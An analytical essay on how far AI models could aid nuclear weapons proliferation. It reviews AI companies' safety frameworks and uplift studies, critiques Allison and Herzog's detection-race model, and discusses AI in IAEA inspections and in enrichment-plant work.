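Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that sets out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's main policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and European law.

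| Framework | Treatment of nuclear weapons | Users its weapon thresholds have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A subject for research, not one of the tracked categories | Chiefly novices, and experts developing new threats |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Named as a risk, but the levels describe only biological and chemical threats | The same |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold of their own | Individuals, small groups and well-funded teams |
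| Google, April 2026 | Two levels, a critical one and a lower one, both shared with chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Groups with low to medium resources |

OpenAI tests each major new model for the risks it tracks and prepares safeguards against them. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company does not say which of these conditions nuclear weapons fail to meet, but its 2026 explanation points to measurability. It argues that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, and fissile material and special equipment are hard to get. OpenAI (2026) also wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so nuclear weapons were still outside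 the tracked categories in May 2026.

The history of nuclear programmes provides good support for the point about material. The point about secrecy is weaker for a first fission bomb, since three physicists at Livermore designed one from published literature. The difficulty of measuring a risk in public is a reason for governments to measure it in private, as the NNSA has done with Claude, not evidence that the risk is low.

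Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its October 2024 policy, according to the summary in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones in its criteria for which models needed stronger protection. The weapon thresholds in the July 2026 version mention only chemical and biological weapons, but the separate framework that Anthropic publishes to comply with Californian law still covers nuclear risk.

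These frameworks are mostly about individuals, small groups and teams with modest budgets, whereas every state in the history of nuclear proliferation had its own physicists and enrichment plants. Anthropic's framework comes closest to covering such governments. It has a threshold for models that could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields that affect the balance of power, such as weapons development. For now, though, the company tests for this only in AI research, which it considers easier to measure.

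### Evidence from other kinds of weapon

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources alone. Measuring it properly requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made for Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with little training drew up plans for attacks, some with the help of a model that had not yet been released and some with only an ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. A third group planned without the model, then revised their plans with it.

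The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The nuclear scenario involved acquiring and moving something that already existed. It left out production and weaponisation, which the chemical and biological scenarios included, so the study does not show whether a model helps people design a nuclear weapon. The participants had taken at most two courses in nuclear science, which makes the study a poor guide to what trained physicists would gain.

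Anthropic's tests in biology and chemistry more directly address whether a model can replace scarce specialists. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, its June 2026 safety report on the model, Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the higher threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

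Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in a later card, for Mythos 5.1. It held, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which it describes as the limiting factor in developing new biological and chemical weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of how the company decided this, reports that the newest automated test for this threshold, as far as the reviewers knew, dated from a card released on 28 May 2026, before either Mythos model's card. Older tests can miss what newer models can do, so the conclusion deserves some caution.

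Whether these results apply to nuclear weapons depends on whether expertise is the "limiting factor" there too. If rare talent is what limits a new biological weapon, a model that replaces that talent removes the limit. A state that is still making its fissile material would gain much less from the same model, because the basic design is unlikely to be what delays it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) makes the same assumption in modelling how AI might change the risk of new nuclear states over ten years. In the model, AI quickly shortens design work, while "material throughput and physics impose hard stops". These limits are inputs to the model, so its results are not evidence for them. In one of its six scenarios, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. The best models had passed that level on well-defined calculations by October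 2026.

### Groups without a state

AI companies worry most about terrorist groups, the users furthest from being able to make fissile material. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the participating experts thought the gravest dangers were the theft of material that could be used in a weapon and the sabotage of nuclear plants. They saw obtaining this material, rather than a lack of knowledge, as the main obstacle for terrorist groups. They thought AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones, mainly by helping people gather and combine scattered information.

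The Forum concludes that strengthening security at nuclear plants and storage sites may do more good than restricting AI models. This conclusion also suits the companies that fund the Forum, though the reasoning does not depend on who funds it. The experts noted that most of the reasoning would apply to any other critical infrastructure, and they described the whole analysis as preliminary.

The workshop organisers left out weapon design because outsiders cannot study it without classified information. The finding that knowledge is not the main obstacle is therefore an expert judgement that no one at the workshops tested. It also applies to groups that have no nuclear material. A model's help would matter more to a group that had already stolen enough for a weapon, though most of the remaining work would be practical. Protecting the material therefore becomes more important as models improve,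 because better advice alone does not make it easier to obtain.

### Inside the weapons laboratories

The established nuclear powers can use AI with fewer restrictions than anyone else. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had been working with the NNSA for more than a year on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

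These laboratories hold test results, simulation programs checked against them, and decades of classified reports, all of which a newcomer's model would lack. A model working with this material can compare its answers with what happened in real explosions. It might also help to train new staff, who can no longer learn from nuclear tests. Experienced designers could record more of their reasoning for a model to search and explain.

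A model trained on written records lacks whatever their writers could not put into words, and it cannot retrieve information that nobody recorded, which would have been the problem with Fogbank. Novices may also trust a fluent answer too readily, as one senior designer said they did with the simulation codes.

The established nuclear powers probably gain more in absolute terms, because they have the data, the codes and the people to check a model's work. But the gain may not change much, because they already have reliable weapons and a faster design process adds no warheads if the factories cannot keep up. The end of American testing made new types of warhead much harder to develop, so AI could still matter for vertical proliferation if it helped a state to develop them without tests.

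New nuclear programs differ greatly in how much they could gain from an AI model. Good advice would have done little for Libya, which could not keep its equipment running. Saddam Hussein could in principle have used a model to check his scientists' promises independently, but only if someone had supplied honest data, which the scientists had strong reasons to withhold. Better calculations would not have helped South Africa build its first device sooner, because it was waiting for uranium.

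A state would gain most from AI models if it had enough fissile material and competent engineers but too few weapon specialists. Replacing any of the missing expertise with a model would then save time directly. Iran may now be in that position, if its enriched uranium is still usable. A model that could do even part of its dead scientists' theoretical work would reduce the delay their deaths caused. Iran would still need people who could machine the parts, run the experiments and judge the results.

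Khlaaf's worry about secrets may also become more relevant as AI spreads through the nuclear industry. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that using generative AI in nuclear work could put nonproliferation, among other things, at risk. A model can reveal sensitive documents only if it has seen them, but laboratories, plant operators and regulators all have good reasons to let models read theirs. The more of them do so, the more an adversary could learn by stealing a model instead of recruiting an expert.

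## How AI might change the material barrier

Even if an AI model could do the work of every weapon specialist a state lacked, the state would still need a plant to make fissile material. Such a plant takes years to build, and other governments may find it before it has made enough. AI could therefore ease the material barrier by helping the state build and run the plant faster or keep it secret for longer.

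*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2025 article by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, describes a race between technologies that help states hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. Its model gives each side an abstract score and assumes that AI quickly shortens design work. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the question, not as a forecast.

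### Allison and Herzog's model

P(t) is a state's ability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. Allison and Herzog call the difference the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, the model's year 0, P is 20 and D is 50, so the detectors start 30 points ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

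The growth rate, g, has three possible values. Without a ceiling, the slow rate of 0.23 a year would double P every three years, roughly the pace at which 3D printing has spread. The medium rate, 0.33, would double it every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. The fast rate, 1.19, would double it every seven months, which is how quickly some AI abilities have doubled. Because the ceiling slows growth from the start, P takes four years to double in the slow case.

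D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. It gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7. In the slow case, P catches up while D is 55:

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

e^(−0.23t) = (120/55 − 1) / 5 ≈ 0.236

t ≈ 6.3 years

When D rises to 59 in year 7, P has just reached 60, so the proliferators keep their lead.

Another formula converts the index into the chance that others detect a secret attempt to build a weapon:

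chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Detectors ten points ahead find 98 percent of attempts, and those ten points behind find 12 percent. The chance of detection never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume a rate of one attempt every 20 years and add up the attempts that escape detection over a decade.

They also try two changes. The first is a large investment in detection, which raises D to 82 in three steps by year 6 and makes the detectors more discriminating. In the second, states grow bolder as P pulls ahead, making up to four times as many attempts. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

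| Growth of P | Rate a year | Ordinary detection | Better detection | Ordinary detection, bolder states | Better detection, bolder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected number of 0.40 means a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt, and 1.44 means a 76 percent chance.

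When states don't grow bolder, the risk depends almost entirely on how many years P spends ahead of D. The chance of escaping detection rises sharply around the crossing point, from nearly zero to nearly 90 percent, so each year in the lead adds about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts. In the slow case P leads for 3.7 years, which gives 0.17. This is also why better detection hardly helps in the fast case, where it delays the crossing by only four months, from year 1.1 to year 1.4. In the medium case it delays the crossing from year 4.4 to year 7.2 and halves the risk.

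### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured P or D, so the starting values are judgements. The detectors' 30-point lead in 2025 makes detection practically certain in the model. Allison and Herzog write that they chose the slope of the detection curve to match the IAEA's target of catching about 90 percent of significant diversions, but their formula gives 90 percent only when the detectors are about five points ahead. Detection has been much less reliable in practice. Libya's centrifuge programme went unnoticed for about 16 years.

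The growth rates are also hard to justify. The time between two OpenAI releases is weak evidence of how fast a state's ability to hide a plant will double. AI models have become very good at physics calculations, but that skill does not make a building harder to see.

Allison and Herzog assume that each of ten capable states has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They compare this rate with four secret programmes discovered since 1991, but their list omits Libya and any programmes that remain undiscovered. The extra attempts they assume bolder states would make are more speculative, because governments would have to notice that they were far ahead on a scale that nobody can measure. They acknowledge that they based these settings on what seemed plausible rather than on precedent.

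The model also assumes that whether an attempt escapes detection is settled at a single moment. Real programmes take years, and others can discover them at any point. Many also fail. Hymans counts seven failures among the ten programmes begun since 1970. An expected 0.40 undetected attempts would therefore mean far fewer than 0.40 new nuclear states within the decade.

A more basic problem is that the model cannot show which barrier AI lowers, because P combines expertise, computing and materials in one number. P covers AI advice on weapon design, faster simulation, and better ways to make parts for enrichment plants. A state that used AI only to improve its bomb design would raise P, although its enrichment plant would be as visible as before.

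The model represents materials only as a ceiling on P, set by the limits of physics and production. The ceiling is 120, about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches and well above the 82 that better detection reaches. P therefore eventually overtakes D in every case, and the calculation determines only when. If the ceiling were 50, P would never pass D, however fast AI improved, and the expected number of undetected attempts in the fast case would fall from 0.40 to about 0.03. Allison and Herzog concluded that the ceiling was of secondary importance because they tested only values between 100 and 140.

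There is some reason to think AI could do little to weaken the material barrier, because an enrichment plant needs uranium, power and thousands of working machines whether people or AI designed it. But a new kind of machine can make plants much less conspicuous, as the centrifuge did. AI would weaken the barrier substantially if it led to another such machine, while help with existing methods would probably have a smaller effect.

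### Errors in the published version

The article gives an infinite crossing time for the slow case with better detection, meaning that the detectors keep their lead forever. But under the article's own formula, P passes 82 at about year 10.3. This doesn't affect the results for the decade, because P is only 80 in year 10. However, this is the only case in which better detection seems to remove the danger, when it actually postpones the crossing by only four years.

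Allison and Herzog give the detection formula twice, with opposite signs. Under their equation 2, a state that was better at hiding would be more likely to be caught. Equation 5, the version given above, has the correct sign and roughly reproduces their results, whereas equation 2 would make slow growth the most dangerous case. The wrong sign is therefore probably a mistake in writing up the model, though it recurs in an appendix.

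Another inconsistency is that their formula gives little support for raising the minimum chance of detection, which they recommend as one of the two most effective policies. They write that raising it from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast cases, but by their formula it would cut the chance of escaping detection from at most 90 percent to at most 85, and so reduce the risk by only about 6 percent.

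They conclude more broadly that if AI improves very fast, governments will gain more from limiting the spread of AI models, or from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb, than from better detectors. The argument for reducing motives holds whatever AI can do, but the argument for limiting AI models depends on AI being what makes programmes harder to detect, which their own model assumes.

### Montgomery's doubts and the authors' reply

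Montgomery, whose four stages of technological spread explain many of the Khan network's failures, expects AI to make little net difference. States seeking weapons would have to adopt it and reorganise their programmes around it, and other governments would respond, as they did when they tightened export controls after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and again after the exposure of the Khan network. Each side's moves tend to provoke a response that restores the balance, which Montgomery calls "quasi-homeostasis", a term he borrows from the political scientist Robert Jervis. He thinks AI may at first give more help to those trying to detect secret programmes than to those running them.

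Allison and Herzog reply that AI spreads differently from centrifuges. Companies develop general-purpose models for ordinary customers, so a state is likely to have people who already know how to use them. Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, for example, became the core of its military drone operations. Allison and Herzog also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge automatically, and perhaps to combine with 3D printing to get around controls on equipment.

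This is a good reply about access to AI, since a physicist can start using an AI model the same day, whereas Libya had to order its centrifuges through a smuggling network. It is less convincing about producing material. Drone racers had practised the skill the army needed, but people who use AI models at work have not practised running an enrichment plant. The article does not show that a model can pass on that kind of experience.

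Both sides agree that detection improves in response to events, but they disagree about whether it will improve fast enough. The model cannot settle this because it omits Montgomery's feedback and has detection improve in fixed years, however fast P is growing. The historical record supports Montgomery's view that detection responds to events, but not that it responds fast enough, since Pakistan and North Korea both got nuclear weapons before the controls caught up.

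### AI in inspections

European inspectors have begun using AI to review surveillance footage from nuclear plants. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that cut the number of events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11. The Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters. An outside test would be more convincing because the Centre developed the tool itself, but inspectors helped validate it and are now introducing it across the European Union.

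The tool has limited uses despite the 98 percent reduction. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that inspectors train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, because objects and activities vary so much between plants. The tool also works only where inspectors already have cameras, so it makes checking that a declared plant is not diverting material faster, but it cannot find an undeclared plant. It would help detect secret plants only indirectly, if the inspectorates spent the time they saved looking for them.

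*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a 2024 summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that the IAEA uses AI to analyse satellite images and scientific publications to check that states have no undeclared nuclear plants or activities. It warns that AI can also produce fake information, including manipulated satellite images.

The IAEA has limited data to analyse. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) describes a video that gave the agency's totals for 2025 as nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, or about eight images a day for the whole world. AI could help choose which places to photograph and could examine the images faster, but it can't use satellite images to find a plant that hasn't been photographed.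 National intelligence agencies have their own satellites and sometimes share what they find.

AI has helped analysts monitor sites they already know about. Defense One (2021) reported that Stanford University researchers used commercial AI tools to track the number of construction workers at a new Iranian facility near Natanz. Identifying the purpose of an unfamiliar building is much harder. In 2024, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described how analysts and students compared thermal and ordinary images. It noted that no method could yet determine automatically whether a site was making nuclear weapons.

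General tests of AI on satellite images support the same conclusion. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models that handle both images and text on 28 kinds of task, using 9,295 images, and found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. This is only moderate evidence about inspections, because the benchmark covers Earth observation in general, and companies have released much stronger models since it appeared in March. Montgomery cites a more relevant failure, a pilot study in which a machine-learning system searched news articles and missed known proliferation risks. But that study dates from early 2021, before the current kind of language model was in wide use.

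The IAEA's plans support Allison and Herzog's view that official bodies adopt technology slowly. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announced an initiative to find and implement uses for AI. It lists AI tools and new kinds of satellite data among 17 top priorities that especially need outside support. The agency's workload is growing, and although its regular budget pays for inspections, improvements depend heavily on voluntary contributions. A company selling AI models, by contrast, can pay for improvements from its sales.

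Some of the IAEA's caution about AI is deliberate. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state was keeping its promises. Accusing a government of hiding nuclear material can have grave consequences, so the agency needs evidence that it can explain to other states.

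Detection also depends on access, which better technology cannot guarantee. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium had survived the attacks or where it was. Grossi, the agency's chief, said that inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and any material was missing. Five months later the agency still could not account for the uranium.

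In Allison and Herzog's model, D is a single number for the whole world and never falls. In reality, it differs between countries, and in Iran it fell sharply in June 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. When a state shuts inspectors out, the loss of access could easily outweigh several years of progress in image analysis.

### Could AI speed up the plants?

There is less evidence about whether AI could make fissile material available sooner than about whether it could hide the plant that produces it. The IAEA's workshop report warned that AI might be used to produce nuclear material, including in enrichment and reprocessing. Allison and Herzog suggest that it could guide decisions about enrichment plants, reactors and the treatment of spent fuel. Neither work estimates how much time this would save.

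The history of centrifuges gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Kemp found that developing a centrifuge took about two years on average, and Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that an industrial country would need five years to produce highly enriched uranium. That leaves about three years for making the machines, building the plant and getting it to work. If AI halved the development time, the country would have the material about a year sooner. To save much more, AI would have to speed up the industrial work.

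AI could still help engineers with part of that work, such as finding out why large numbers of machines will not run together. It could also help a state avoid a poor choice of design at the start. Kemp estimates that Pakistan spent about four years longer on its advanced centrifuge design than independent programmes usually spent on a simpler one, and a model familiar with the published history might well have advised against the advanced design. Such expertise could ease the material barrier, but only for a state whose managers would accept the advice and whose workers could carry it out.

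Robots could do more than language models to lower the material barrier, because they might take over some of the precise manufacturing that delayed Pakistan, Iran and Libya. But a state would have to obtain the robots, set them up and keep them running. If it bought them abroad, it would depend on foreign suppliers, as Khan's customers did. A country like Libya, which could not maintain even far simpler equipment, would gain little. An industrial country would gain more, but it could already build a plant without robots.

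3D printing is a useful comparison because it was also expected to replace skilled manufacturing. Drawing on a 2017 German parliamentary assessment, Montgomery writes that it was slow, was poorly suited to large parts, and needed manual work before and after printing, and that engineers knew less about how printed parts would behave. Another 2017 study found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk of proliferation. Both findings are nine years old, and printers have probably improved. But Montgomery's point about visibility does not depend on printer quality, since a plant full of printed centrifuges would be about as noticeable as one full of ordinary ones.

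Montgomery expects 3D printing to contribute more to vertical than to horizontal proliferation, because advanced nuclear states have the skills and machinery to use it. The same is likely true of AI in manufacturing.
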